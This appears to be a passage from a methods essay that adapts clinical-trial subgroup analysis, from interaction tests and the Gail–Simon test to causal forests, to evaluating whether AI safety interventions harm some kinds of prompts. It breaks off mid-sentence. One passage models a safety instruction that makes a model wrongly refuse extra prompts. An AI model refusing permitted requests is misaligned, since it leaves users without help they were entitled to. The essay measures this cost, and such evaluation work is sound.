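The TRITON-TIMI 38 trial compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, clopidogrel and the newer prasugrel, in patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, nearly all of whom had a procedure to open a blocked artery. *Prasugrel versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wiviott, Braunwald and colleagues, 2007) reports that 9.9% of patients on prasugrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 12.1% on clopidogrel. But prasugrel raised the rate of major bleeding from 1.8% to 2.4%.

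Wiviott and colleagues then looked for patients in whom the bleeding might outweigh the benefit. They counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds as one combined outcome. Among people with an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke" whose symptoms pass), the combined rate was 23.0% on prasugrel and 16.0% on clopidogrel. Six of these patients on prasugrel bled inside the skull, and none on clopidogrel did. In everyone else, the combined rate was 11.8% on prasugrel and 13.8% on clopidogrel.

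People with an earlier stroke made up 3.8% of the trial. The weighted sum from the first section is therefore 0.962 × (−2.0) + 0.038 × 7.0 = −1.7 points, which matches the overall result. By the formula b/(b + h), the average effect would have been harmful only if this group had made up more than 22% of patients.

Wiviott and colleagues had not planned to analyze this subgroup. Prasugrel's effect did not differ significantly across the major subgroups they had specified in advance. They found the harm in later exploratory analyses, which also suggested no net benefit in patients aged 75 or over or weighing less than 60 kg. Earlier research on stroke patients supported the finding of harm, because combining two anti-clotting drugs had caused more bleeding in the skull than using one.

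The FDA treated the finding as real when it approved prasugrel in 2009, and the label ruled out the drug for anyone with an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. A more recent review, *Current Strategies to Guide the Antiplatelet Therapy in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, gives the same advice. Such a warning makes the finding hard to check, because researchers can't easily justify giving the drug to those patients again. Clopidogrel was available as an alternative, so avoiding prasugrel in this small group would do little harm even if the finding was a false alarm.

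### Dexamethasone for patients who needed no oxygen

RECOVERY tested dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, in people in hospital with Covid-19. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report that 22.9% of patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who received only usual care. After adjustment for age, dexamethasone reduced the death rate by 12.3 percentage points among patients on ventilators and 4.2 points among those on oxygen. Among patients receiving neither, 17.8% of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 14.0% of those who weren't.

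The benefit varied with how much help patients needed to breathe (chi-squared test for trend across the three groups = 11.6, p ≈ 0.0007). But the confidence interval for patients receiving no breathing support runs from an 8% reduction in the death rate to a 55% increase. The trial therefore provides good evidence that the effect differed between groups, but weak evidence that the treatment helped some groups and harmed others. The next section covers the Gail–Simon test, which checks for such opposite effects.

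The harm had looked more certain before the trial ended. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* describes a meeting on 28 May 2020, when the committee had data on 1,998 patients assigned to dexamethasone. The data already showed an overall benefit but also suggested significant harm to patients who needed no oxygen. The committee thought it important to complete the follow-up before revealing the results to the trial team. In the final data, the harm was no longer statistically significant.

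Horby and colleagues had planned six subgroup comparisons, including one by level of breathing support. They suggest that early in the illness the virus is still multiplying, so suppressing the immune response may do harm, whereas later inflammation causes much of the damage. In support of this, dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients with symptoms for more than a week but not among those with more recent symptoms. These two groups overlap heavily with the breathing-support groups, so this result isn't independent evidence.

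British, European, US and World Health Organization guidelines soon recommended steroids for patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Dexamethasone had shown no benefit in patients who needed neither, which gave doctors a good reason not to prescribe it to them even without establishing that it harmed them.

### Star signs and claims that failed

A well-known warning about trusting subgroup results comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group reported in 1988 that aspirin reduced deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the researchers also divided patients by astrological sign. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% (standard error 13 points) among people born under Gemini or Libra, but reduced them by 28% (standard error 5 points) among everyone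 else.

A simple comparison of these two effects gives a difference of 37 points, with a standard error of √(13² + 5²) ≈ 14 and a p-value of about 0.008. That would look convincing if someone had named Gemini and Libra in advance. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, so it isn't surprising that one pair stands out this much.

The corresponding p-value for stroke history in TRITON-TIMI 38 was almost the same, at 0.006. Wiviott and colleagues also found their subgroup by searching. The main reason to believe their result is the earlier evidence about bleeding after a stroke, and there is no comparable evidence for people born under Gemini.

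A benefit seen in one group of patients may not hold up in a later trial, even when it has a plausible medical explanation. The PRAISE trial (Packer et al., 1996) tested the blood-pressure drug amlodipine in patients with severe heart failure. The drug appeared to cut deaths by 46% in patients whose condition did not come from blocked coronary arteries, but showed no benefit in the rest. The researchers had separated the two groups before assigning treatments, which protects against chance imbalances. They then ran a second trial, PRAISE-2, only in the kind of patient who had seemed to benefit, and found no benefit (hazard ratio for death 1.09, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.29).

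Researchers rarely run follow-up trials to check subgroup claims. *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 had a significant interaction test, which checks whether the treatment's effect differs between subgroups. Later studies had tried to corroborate just five of those 46 claims, and none was corroborated.

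Five attempts are too few to estimate how often subgroup claims are true. Even if half of all attempts succeeded, five in a row would fail about 3% of the time, and some follow-up studies may have been too small to detect a real difference. The review gives stronger evidence that most claims go unchecked. Pooling patient data from several trials could help, but *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* found that researchers often plan and report such analyses poorly.

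### The ICEMAN criteria

The Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN) gives reviewers a consistent way to judge a subgroup claim. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* and Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, describe its five questions for randomised trials:

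1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a small number of characteristics?
5. If the characteristic is a continuous measurement, such as age, did they avoid choosing an arbitrary cut-off?

The reviewer then rates the claim's credibility as very low, low, moderate or high. The table applies the first four questions to the trials above.

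| | IPASS | TRITON-TIMI 38 | RECOVERY | ISIS-2 star signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted | Yes, from earlier studies | No | None stated in the paper | No |
| Earlier evidence | Strong | Some, on bleeding | Indirect | None |
| Interaction p-value | Below 0.001 | 0.006 | About 0.0007 (trend) | About 0.008 |
| Characteristics tested | A few, planned | Unstated number, unplanned | Six, planned | 12 signs |

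None of these four subgroups depends on a numerical cut-off. The fifth question does apply to the other findings from TRITON-TIMI 38, because a different age or weight threshold might have changed the results.

The interaction test, which checks whether an effect differs between subgroups, matters more than whether a subgroup's own result is significant. In a trial of aspirin in healthy older people, 14 participants aged 85 or over had an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) on aspirin, compared with 24 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.51, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.99, which just excludes 1. *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* nevertheless dismisses the apparent benefit, because the numbers were small and the interaction test for age gave a p-value of 0.15.

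ICEMAN measures how believable a difference between subgroups is, but that is only part of deciding what to do. The prasugrel finding would score lower than the gefitinib one, but it can take less evidence to justify caution about a possible rise in deaths and bleeding than to justify treatment for a possible benefit.

### Why low-risk patients can lose from a treatment that works

A treatment can also harm some patients when its relative effect is the same for everyone. Suppose a drug multiplies each patient's risk of a heart attack, r, by a constant relative risk, RR, and causes a serious bleed with probability s. If a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the net benefit is

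r(1 − RR) − s

The first term grows with the patient's baseline risk r, the risk without treatment, but the second doesn't. Treatment does more harm than good when r is below s/(1 − RR).

For example, suppose the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks (RR = 0.75) and causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients. The break-even risk is then 0.01/0.25 = 4%.

| Baseline risk | Share of patients | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 | Bleeds caused per 1,000 | Net benefit per 1,000 |
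|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 8% | 30% | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 20% | 20% | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| All (7.4%) | 100% | 18.5 | 10 | +8.5 |

The drug prevents more harm than it causes overall, but half the patients would be better off without it. An interaction test on relative risk would find no difference between groups, because the drug reduces the risk of heart attacks by 25% in every group.

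A safety instruction could have the same kind of effect. Suppose it halves the share of unsafe responses on every topic but makes the model wrongly refuse an extra 1% of prompts. On a topic where 10% of responses had been unsafe, it would prevent five unsafe responses per 100 prompts and add one wrong refusal. On a topic where only 1% had been unsafe, it would prevent an average of 0.5 unsafe responses per 100 prompts and still add one wrong refusal. An evaluator who weighs the two kinds of failure equally should therefore look for net harm on the topics where the original model was safest.

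### The PATH statement

Ordinary subgroup analysis divides patients by one characteristic at a time, such as sex or age. But each patient belongs to many such groups, and the results for those groups may favor different treatments. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) provides guidance from a panel of 16 experts on two approaches to predicting a treatment's effect from several characteristics together.

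In risk modelling, researchers first build or borrow a model that predicts each patient's baseline risk from characteristics such as age and medical history. They then divide the trial's patients into bands of predicted risk, often quarters, and compare the treatments within each band. With x for the patient's characteristics, r(x) for the predicted risk score and T for treatment (1 if the patient receives it and 0 if not), a typical model is

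log-odds of the outcome = a + b·r(x) + c·T + d·r(x)·T

If d is zero, the treatment has the same effect on the odds for everyone, but the absolute benefit still varies with risk. Kent and colleagues illustrate this with RITA-3, a trial that compared invasive and non-invasive care for patients with acute heart problems. The highest-risk eighth of patients had about eight times as many bad outcomes as the lowest-risk quarter. Invasive care did more good than harm for the high-risk patients but didn't benefit the low-risk ones.

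Effect modelling lets each characteristic change the treatment's effect separately:

log-odds of the outcome = a + Σ bⱼxⱼ + c·T + Σ dⱼxⱼ·T

This is more flexible, but when there are many characteristics, some of the dⱼ will look large by chance. Kent and colleagues limited their recommendations on effect modelling to cases where a particular interaction is already highly credible.

Risk modelling can't replace it entirely. In TRITON-TIMI 38, patients with an earlier stroke had a higher baseline risk than the others (16.0% compared with 13.8%, both on clopidogrel). A model that used stroke history only to predict risk would have raised these patients' predicted absolute benefit from prasugrel, although the drug appeared to harm them. Similarly, doctors can't tell whether gefitinib can act on a lung cancer from how quickly the cancer is likely to progress.

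Selby and colleagues reassessed the two approaches in 2025, using 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and covered 162 trials. They judged credibility with four of the ICEMAN questions, leaving out the one about predicting the direction. Among analyses that reported differences in effect, they rated 87% of the risk-modelling analyses and 32% of the effect-modelling analyses as credible. More than a third of the reports contained a credible difference large enough to justify different treatment for different patients.

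The design of the comparison favours risk modelling. Risk modelling tests a single score, usually with bands chosen in advance, and there is a mathematical reason to expect absolute benefit to rise with risk. Selby and colleagues acknowledge that it should therefore score well on ICEMAN. Kent, who led the PATH statement, was also one of the four reviewers. Even so, the effect models had clear weaknesses. They tested a median of 17 characteristics, often with little earlier evidence for any of them. Of the twelve reports that applied effect modelling to trials with no overall effect, eleven claimed that some patients responded differently, and the reviewers found only three of those claims credible.

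Many of the effect models used machine learning, including 13 that used causal forests (explained in a later section). An effect model can become credible if researchers validate it externally, by checking its predictions on patients whose data were not used to build it. Only 10 of the 41 effect-modelling analyses did this. External validation in medicine may require another trial, but someone testing a safety intervention can often just collect new prompts.

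## How do interaction tests check subgroups chosen in advance?

The interaction tests used in clinical trials can also check whether a safety intervention's effect varies with a characteristic of the inputs, such as their language or length. The evaluator has to name the characteristic in advance. Psychologists developed much of the method while trying to match students to teaching methods, and they found few differences that a school could use.

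### Students and teaching methods

In 1957, experimental psychologists compared the average results of different treatments and dismissed differences between people as error, while a separate group of psychologists measured those differences but didn't vary the treatment. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1957) argued that neither approach could show which person should get which treatment. He wrote that giving everyone the treatment with the best average result is "rarely the best decision", because different treatments may suit different people.

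In one of Cronbach's examples, Wolfgang Böhm showed some children in Vienna a film and gave others the words of its soundtrack to read. The two groups understood the story about equally well on average. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with understanding the film and only 0.30 with understanding the text. If understanding varied about equally in both groups, the film probably worked better for children with high test scores and the text for those with low ones.

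Cronbach called this pattern an aptitude-treatment interaction (ATI), and in 1977 he and Richard Snow published a handbook on the subject. In *Research on Aptitudes*, Snow (1976) gives the handbook's definition of an aptitude as any characteristic that predicts a person's success under a given treatment. The definition covers anxiety as well as ability, and it extends easily to characteristics of prompts. Cronbach and Snow concluded that such interactions exist and some are replicable, but that few are well understood and none were ready for use in teaching. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* more harshly describes the book as "full of null results".

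Some of the better evidence concerned personality. In Domino's experiment, one instructor taught two psychology classes in a structured style and two in a style that encouraged independence. Independent students did better in the classes that encouraged independence, and conforming students did better in the structured ones. Other studies found that anxious students learned more when the teacher did most of the talking. But when Peterson varied structure and participation separately in four high-school classes, the results complicated the earlier explanation.

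In 1975, Cronbach warned that the search for interactions might never end, because the interaction between a treatment and one characteristic may depend on a second characteristic, and that dependence may depend on a third. Cronbach also worried that findings go out of date as conditions change. This worry is at least as serious for language models, since developers replace them so often.

The popular idea that some students learn best from pictures and others from words is also a claim about an interaction. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) describes the evidence it would need. Researchers must sort students by learning style, randomly assign students of each style to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The best method for one style must differ from the best method for another. Pashler and colleagues drew nine hypothetical results,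 all with statistically significant interactions, and only three met this standard. In the other six, the same method worked best for both kinds of student, so a school would gain nothing by teaching them differently.

Pashler and colleagues found only one study that arguably qualified. It began with 324 gifted students, but the relevant result came from 112 who were much stronger in one ability than in the others. The result appeared only after the researchers removed outliers for unspecified reasons. Several better studies found no such pattern. Massa and Mayer, for example, tried nearly 20 measures for separating visual from verbal learners, and none showed that the two groups needed different teaching. Pashler and colleagues add that many versions of the idea remain untested.

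The same standard suits claims that an intervention helps on average but harms a subgroup.

### The interaction regression

The usual model for one characteristic is

Y = β0 + β1T + β2A + β3TA + error

Here Y is the outcome, T is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it, and A is the characteristic. In this section Y measures safe responses, so a positive effect is an improvement. The coefficient β2 describes how safety varies with A in the unmodified model, and β3 describes how the intervention's effect varies with A.

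To find the effect at a particular value a, subtract the prediction for T = 0 from the prediction for T = 1:

(β0 + β1 + β2a + β3a) − (β0 + β2a) = β1 + β3a

The effect is zero at a* = −β1/β3 and has opposite signs on either side.

Suppose an intervention changes the safe-response rate by 8 − 12a percentage points, where a is the share of a prompt's words that are not in English, from 0 to 1. It adds 8 points on prompts entirely in English and subtracts 4 on prompts with no English. The effect is zero at the crossing point, where a is 8/12, or about 0.67. Because the effect is linear in a, the average effect equals the effect at the average value of a. If the average prompt is 20% non-English, the average effect is 8 − 12 × 0.2 = +5.6 points.

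A significant β3 doesn't by itself show harm. If the effect were 8 − 6a, it would also shrink as a rises but would still be +2 points on prompts with no English.

### Where the data establish harm

The crossing point is only an estimate, so prompts just above 0.67 may not really be harmed. The Johnson–Neyman method, which Palmer Johnson and Jerzy Neyman published in 1936, finds the values of a at which the effect differs significantly from zero. If b1 and b3 are the estimates of β1 and β3, the standard error of the effect at a is

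SE(a) = √[Var(b1) + 2a·Cov(b1, b3) + a²·Var(b3)]

At the edge of the significant range, the estimated effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero:

(b1 + b3a)² = 1.96² · SE(a)²

This is a quadratic equation in a. If Var(b1) = 1, Var(b3) = 3 and Cov(b1, b3) = −1.5, the solutions are 0.58 and 0.78.

| Share not in English (a) | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.0 points | +6.0 to +10.0 |
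| 0.50 | +2.0 | +1.0 to +3.0 |
| 0.67 | 0 | −1.1 to +1.1 |
| 0.75 | −1.0 | −2.3 to +0.3 |
| 0.80 | −1.6 | −3.0 to −0.2 |
| 1 | −4.0 | −6.0 to −2.0 |

The data show that the intervention helps when a is below 0.58 and harms when a is above 0.78. Between those values, it could do either. With a quarter as many prompts, the same estimates would show harm only above 0.99. These limits apply to one value of a at a time, and a claim about the whole range at once would need wider intervals.

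The result also depends on a straight line being the right shape. Smith and Sechrest (1991) point out in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions* that lines of almost any shape can pass through two data points, and recommend measuring at three or more. An evaluator who tested only prompts entirely in English and prompts with no English would know little about prompts that mix English with other languages.

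### Ordinal and disordinal interactions

Educational psychologists call quantitative interactions ordinal and qualitative ones, in which the effect changes sign, disordinal.

An interaction can look ordinal because the range tested was too narrow. Smith and Sechrest give the example of two therapies that work equally well when given by therapists with two years' experience, while one works better when given by therapists with four. The other therapy might be better when given by beginners, but a study without beginners couldn't show it. Similarly, if no test prompt in the example above were more than half non-English, the effect would range from +8 to +2 points and the test would miss the harm.

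Smith and Sechrest also advise against splitting a continuous measurement into two groups. If the prompts are spread evenly over a, those above 0.5 lose 1 point on average, but some of them gain and those with no English lose 4 points.

The choice of horizontal axis can make an ordinal interaction look disordinal. Suppose an intervention raises the rate of safe responses from 80% to 90% on ordinary prompts and from 60% to 95% on dialect prompts. If the horizontal axis shows "without" and "with" the intervention and each line shows a kind of prompt, the lines cross, even though the intervention helped on both kinds. Pashler and colleagues show that a crossing supports different treatment for different groups only when the horizontal axis shows the group characteristic and each line shows a treatment.

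Snow considered the distinction unimportant for theory and noted that ordinal interactions can also matter in practice when costs are taken into account. A safety instruction that adds 8 points in one language and 0.5 in another harms neither by this measure, but a developer might still drop it in the second language if it slows responses.

### Why the scale matters

For yes-or-no outcomes, many researchers use logistic regression, which models the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], instead of the rate p. A change in log-odds that moves a rate by many percentage points near 50% moves it by only a few near 0% or 100%. The two scales can therefore disagree about whether an interaction exists:

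| | Safe without | Safe with | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention 1, English | 50% | 66.7% | +16.7 | 2.0 |
| Intervention 1, Swahili | 90% | 94.7% | +4.7 | 2.0 |
| Intervention 2, English | 50% | 60% | +10 | 1.5 |
| Intervention 2, Swahili | 85% | 95% | +10 | 3.4 |

Intervention 1 has an interaction with language only in percentage points, and intervention 2 has one only in log-odds. Both analyses are correct, because "the same effect" means something different on each scale.

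In 1978, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus distinguished interpretable interactions from uninterpretable ones, which could come from two separate effects and a curved relationship between the measured score and the quantity it stands for. Building on this distinction, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that when researchers compare two treatments in two groups, the smallest of the three effects (treatment, group and interaction) is always uninterpretable.

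An interaction in which the subgroup effects have opposite signs avoids this problem. If the effects in two equally weighted subgroups are d1 and d2, the interaction is proportional to |d1 − d2| and the average treatment effect to |d1 + d2|. When the signs differ, |d1 − d2| is always larger, so the interaction can't be the smallest effect. The odds also fall whenever the rate does, so each subgroup's effect has the same sign on both scales.

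The agreement can fail if a model averages log-odds over individual prompts. Suppose the chance of a safe response falls from 50% to 40% on one prompt and rises from 98% to 99.9% on another. The average chance falls from 74% to 70%, but the average log-odds rises. Percentage points are better for detecting harm to users because they correspond to the number of unsafe responses.

### The Gail–Simon test

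Gail and Simon's 1985 test checks directly for a qualitative interaction. Its null hypothesis is that the intervention harms no subgroup or helps no subgroup, so rejecting it means concluding that the intervention does both. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the formulas:

1. In each subgroup, divide the estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-score.
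2. Square the z-scores. Add up the squares for the subgroups with positive effects, then separately for those with negative effects.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums as the test statistic, Q.
4. Calculate the p-value, where K is the number of subgroups:

p = Σ B(h) · P(χ²ₕ > Q), for h from 1 to K − 1

B(h) is the chance of getting h heads in K − 1 tosses of a fair coin, and χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. Hudson and Shojaie (2020) show in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* that with two subgroups, the p-value is half of P(χ²₁ > Q).

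The worked example in the first section had 900 ordinary prompts and 100 in a dialect:

| | Change in safe responses | Standard error | z | z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +10 points | 1.67 | 6.00 | 36.0 |
| Dialect | −15 points | 5.27 | −2.85 | 8.1 |

Here Q is 8.1 and p is about 0.002, which is strong evidence of opposite effects. The standard errors treat the runs with and without the intervention as separate samples. Pairing the runs would usually make the standard errors smaller.

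*Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) describes an equivalent rule for two separate subgroups. At the 5% level, the two estimates must have opposite signs and each must be more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. The threshold is 1.64 rather than the usual 1.96 because, if the null hypothesis is true, at least one of the two estimates points in a direction that its true effect does not. An estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 1.64 standard errors from zero in that direction.

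The test rarely rejects the null hypothesis when both true effects are near zero. It does so only 0.5% of the time if both are exactly zero, and it will often miss small effects with opposite signs. Miller and colleagues found that tests designed to avoid this weakness give strange results, such as a finding of opposite signs when the estimates are almost zero.

The Gail–Simon test gives a p-value of about 0.20 for the three groups in the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone, so the evidence of opposite effects was weak.

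Adding subgroups makes the test harder to pass. Gail and Simon compared two drug combinations in four groups of breast cancer patients. Held (2024), in *gailSimon*, lists the differences in outcome as +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 percentage points. The first group's z-score of 2.07 would have been enough to pass with two subgroups, but with four the p-value was 0.088.

A newer test from *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* reduces this penalty. To test for harm, it sets aside the subgroups whose estimates point toward benefit, doubles the one-sided p-values of the rest, and corrects only for the number of subgroups left. It then tests for benefit in the same way, and both results must be significant. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applied it to the breast cancer data and got a p-value of 0.040.

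The gain is larger when an intervention helps nearly every subgroup. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 subgroups for harm and gets a p-value of 0.001 for two of them and close to 1 for the other 98. The ordinary Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.001 by 100, giving 0.1. The newer method doubles 0.001 and multiplies by two, giving 0.004. It requires independent subgroup estimates, so it doesn't suit overlapping subgroups such as "Swahili prompts" and "medical prompts".

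A significant result may still be wrong. *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients* advises doctors to disbelieve most apparent qualitative interactions, because later trials have usually failed to replicate them.

### Paired runs and prompt templates

An evaluator who has run every prompt with and without the intervention can use a simpler regression. For each prompt, subtract the safe-response rate without the intervention from the rate with it, and call the difference D. Subtracting one version of the interaction model from the other leaves

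D = β1 + β3A + error

The terms β0 and β2A cancel, along with anything else that makes a prompt equally easy or hard for both versions. The crossing point and the Johnson–Neyman limits work as before, and the evaluator can add terms for other characteristics.

If A is the original model's safe-response rate on the prompt, it has to be measured on separate runs from those used to calculate D. If the same runs were used for both, an unusually high number of safe responses by chance would raise A and lower D.

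Test prompts are often not independent, because developers generate many of them by filling in the blanks of a few templates. An intervention may work unusually well or badly on one template's wording. For prompt i from template j, a mixed model allows for this with two extra terms:

Dᵢⱼ = β1 + β3Aᵢⱼ + uⱼ + vⱼAᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The random effect uⱼ lets the average effect vary between templates, and vⱼ lets the influence of A vary too. The remaining error is eᵢⱼ.

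Leaving these terms out can make results look more certain than they are. The standard errors in the Johnson–Neyman example are calculated for 3,600 independent prompts, spread evenly over a, whose differences have a standard deviation of 30 points around the line. Suppose instead that the prompts came from 72 templates, each with 50 prompts and a single value of a, and that differences between templates accounted for a tenth of the variance around the line. The variance of the estimates would then be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, so the 3,600 prompts would give only as much precision as about 610 independent ones. The interval for prompts with no English would widen from (−6.0, −2.0) to (−8.8, +0.8), and the test would no longer establish harm at any value of a.

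The evaluator can recover much of that precision by writing every template in several languages. They can then compare languages within each template, which cancels out uⱼ. More templates help too, but more prompts from the same templates help little.

In simulations, *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) found that when a treatment affects some questions on a questionnaire more than others, a model that assumes the same effect on every question can produce a false interaction between the treatment and patients' baseline characteristics. A safety benchmark that combines very different questions into one score could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

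### Characteristics and combinations left out

A regression can test only the characteristics that the evaluator has recorded. In the gefitinib trial, no analysis of age, sex or smoking history would have revealed the harm to patients without the EGFR mutation. Similarly, a safety evaluator who labels prompts only by language and topic could miss worse responses to prompts that contain a table or mention a child's age.

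The regression can also miss a combination of recorded characteristics. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of four kinds of prompt, and an intervention changes their safe-response rates as follows:

| | Short prompts | Long prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +8 points | −2 | +3 |
| Swahili | −2 | +8 | +3 |
| Average | +3 | +3 | +3 |

The average effect is the same in both languages and at both lengths. A model with one interaction term for language and another for length would estimate both terms as zero, although the intervention harms half the prompts. Finding the harm requires a term that multiplies intervention, language and length together.

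If an evaluator suspects that combination, they can add its term, but adding a term for every possible combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024) notes that researchers using this kind of regression typically include only interactions between the treatment and one characteristic at a time, while real differences in effect can be much more complex.

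## How does a causal forest find subgroups that nobody named?

A causal forest needs only a list of features, such as each prompt's language, length and topic, rather than one chosen characteristic to test, as an interaction test does. It searches combinations of these features for groups in which the intervention has different effects. The forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree splits the prompts in two by one feature, then keeps splitting each part until the groups, called leaves, are small.

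An ordinary random forest (Breiman, 2001) splits the data in ways that help predict an outcome. It would separate prompts that often draw unsafe responses from prompts that rarely do, but the intervention may not be what makes a prompt risky. Slice discovery, which looks for clusters of errors, has the same limitation. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) adapted the trees to search for differences in effect. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) extended the method and released it in a free software package called grf.

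In this section, Y is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, so a positive effect means harm. T is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. The full method suits data in which each conversation received only one version of the model.

### Subtracting what the features predict

The software begins by growing two ordinary forests. One predicts the outcome from the features, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], without looking at which version the conversation received. The other predicts the chance that the conversation received the intervention, e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x). The software then subtracts both predictions:

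Ỹ = Y − m(X)

T̃ = T − e(X)

The prediction for each conversation comes only from trees that did not use that conversation. Suppose prompts about weapons draw unsafe responses 40% of the time and prompts about cooking 1% of the time. Subtracting m(x) removes this difference, which could otherwise hide a much smaller effect of the intervention. If the developer assigned the versions at random, e(x) is known, and the evaluator can enter it directly.

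The subtraction matters most when treatment wasn't assigned at random. Athey and colleagues simulated data in which the same features influenced both the outcome and the chance of treatment. When the treatment's effect also varied, subtracting the predictions cut the mean squared error by 52% to 63%. It made almost no difference in their simulations with random assignment, but the features in those simulations didn't influence the average outcome, so there was nothing to subtract. *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) ran other simulations and found that grf's way of making these predictions left some bias. Dividing the data into several parts and predicting each part from the others removed that bias.

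### Choosing the splits

For each tree, the software draws a random subsample of the conversations. At each step it considers a random selection of features and looks for the split with the highest score:

score = (n₁n₂ / n²) · (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

Here n is the number of conversations in the group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in its two parts, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects in those parts. Suppose a group has 800 conversations, half of them with the intervention, and the unsafe rate is 18% without it and 13% with it. The software compares three possible splits:

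| Split | Sizes | Effects (points) | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short / long prompts | 400 / 400 | −6.0 / −4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Without code / with code | 640 / 160 | −8.1 / +7.5 | 15.6 | 39.1 |
| More than two words / one or two words | 784 / 16 | −5.6 / +25.0 | 30.6 | 18.4 |

The split by code scores highest, and it separates conversations that the intervention helped from those it harmed. Very short prompts show a larger difference, but there are only 16 of them, so the size factor in their score is small. That difference also comes from only four unsafe responses, three out of eight with the intervention and one out of eight without it. The software then splits the conversations by code and repeats the search within each part.

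Estimating both effects for every possible split would be slow, so Athey and colleagues use an approximation. It gives each conversation a number for how much that conversation raises or lowers the group's estimated effect. The software can then use these numbers to choose a split, as it would in an ordinary tree.

### Separate data for splitting and estimating

A search through many splits will find apparent differences in effect even when none exist. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and the software tests 20 unrelated yes-or-no features that each divide the conversations in half. If each difference has a standard error of 4 points, the largest will typically be about 8.5 points. Estimating the effects from the same conversations used to choose the split would repeat this false result.

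Wager and Athey prevent this with a rule they call honesty. Within a tree, a conversation's outcome can help choose the splits or estimate the effects in the leaves, but not both. Their usual method divides each subsample in half at random, then uses one half to choose the splits and the other to estimate the effects. A difference that arose by chance in the first half will therefore tend to disappear in the second.

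The software divides the data again for each tree, so each conversation helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others. Honesty still leaves each tree only half of its subsample for finding subgroups, which makes small ones easier to miss.

### From trees to an effect estimate

To estimate the effect on a prompt with features x, the software checks which conversations share its leaf in each tree. Conversation i gets the weight

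αᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ 1{i is in x's leaf} / (size of that leaf)

where B is the number of trees, the sum runs over all of them, and 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. With three trees, a conversation that shares a leaf of 10 in one tree and a leaf of 20 in another has a weight of (1/10 + 1/20 + 0)/3 = 0.05. A high weight means that the trees rarely found a reason to separate the conversation from the prompt.

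The estimated effect, in the form given by Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, is

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) Ỹᵢ T̃ᵢ / Σ αᵢ(x) T̃ᵢ²

If half of the similar conversations received the intervention, this is close to the average of Ỹ among those with the intervention minus the average among those without it.

To compute a confidence interval, grf grows the trees in small batches, and all the trees in a batch draw on the same random half of the data. Estimates differ between batches partly because the batches use different conversations and partly because each has few trees. The software uses the variation within batches to measure the variance that comes from having few trees, then subtracts it from the variance between batches. The result is an estimate of the sampling variance, and the 95% interval is the estimated effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

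These intervals rely on large samples and on effects that change gradually with the features. They also apply to one prompt at a time, so an evaluator who calculates 10,000 effects and picks the most harmful one can't trust its interval.

### Checking the predicted differences

A forest will predict different effects for different prompts even if the true effect is the same for all of them. The evaluator therefore has to check the predictions against conversations that were not used to fit the forest.

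One check is a calibration regression. If τ̄ is the average predicted effect, the model is

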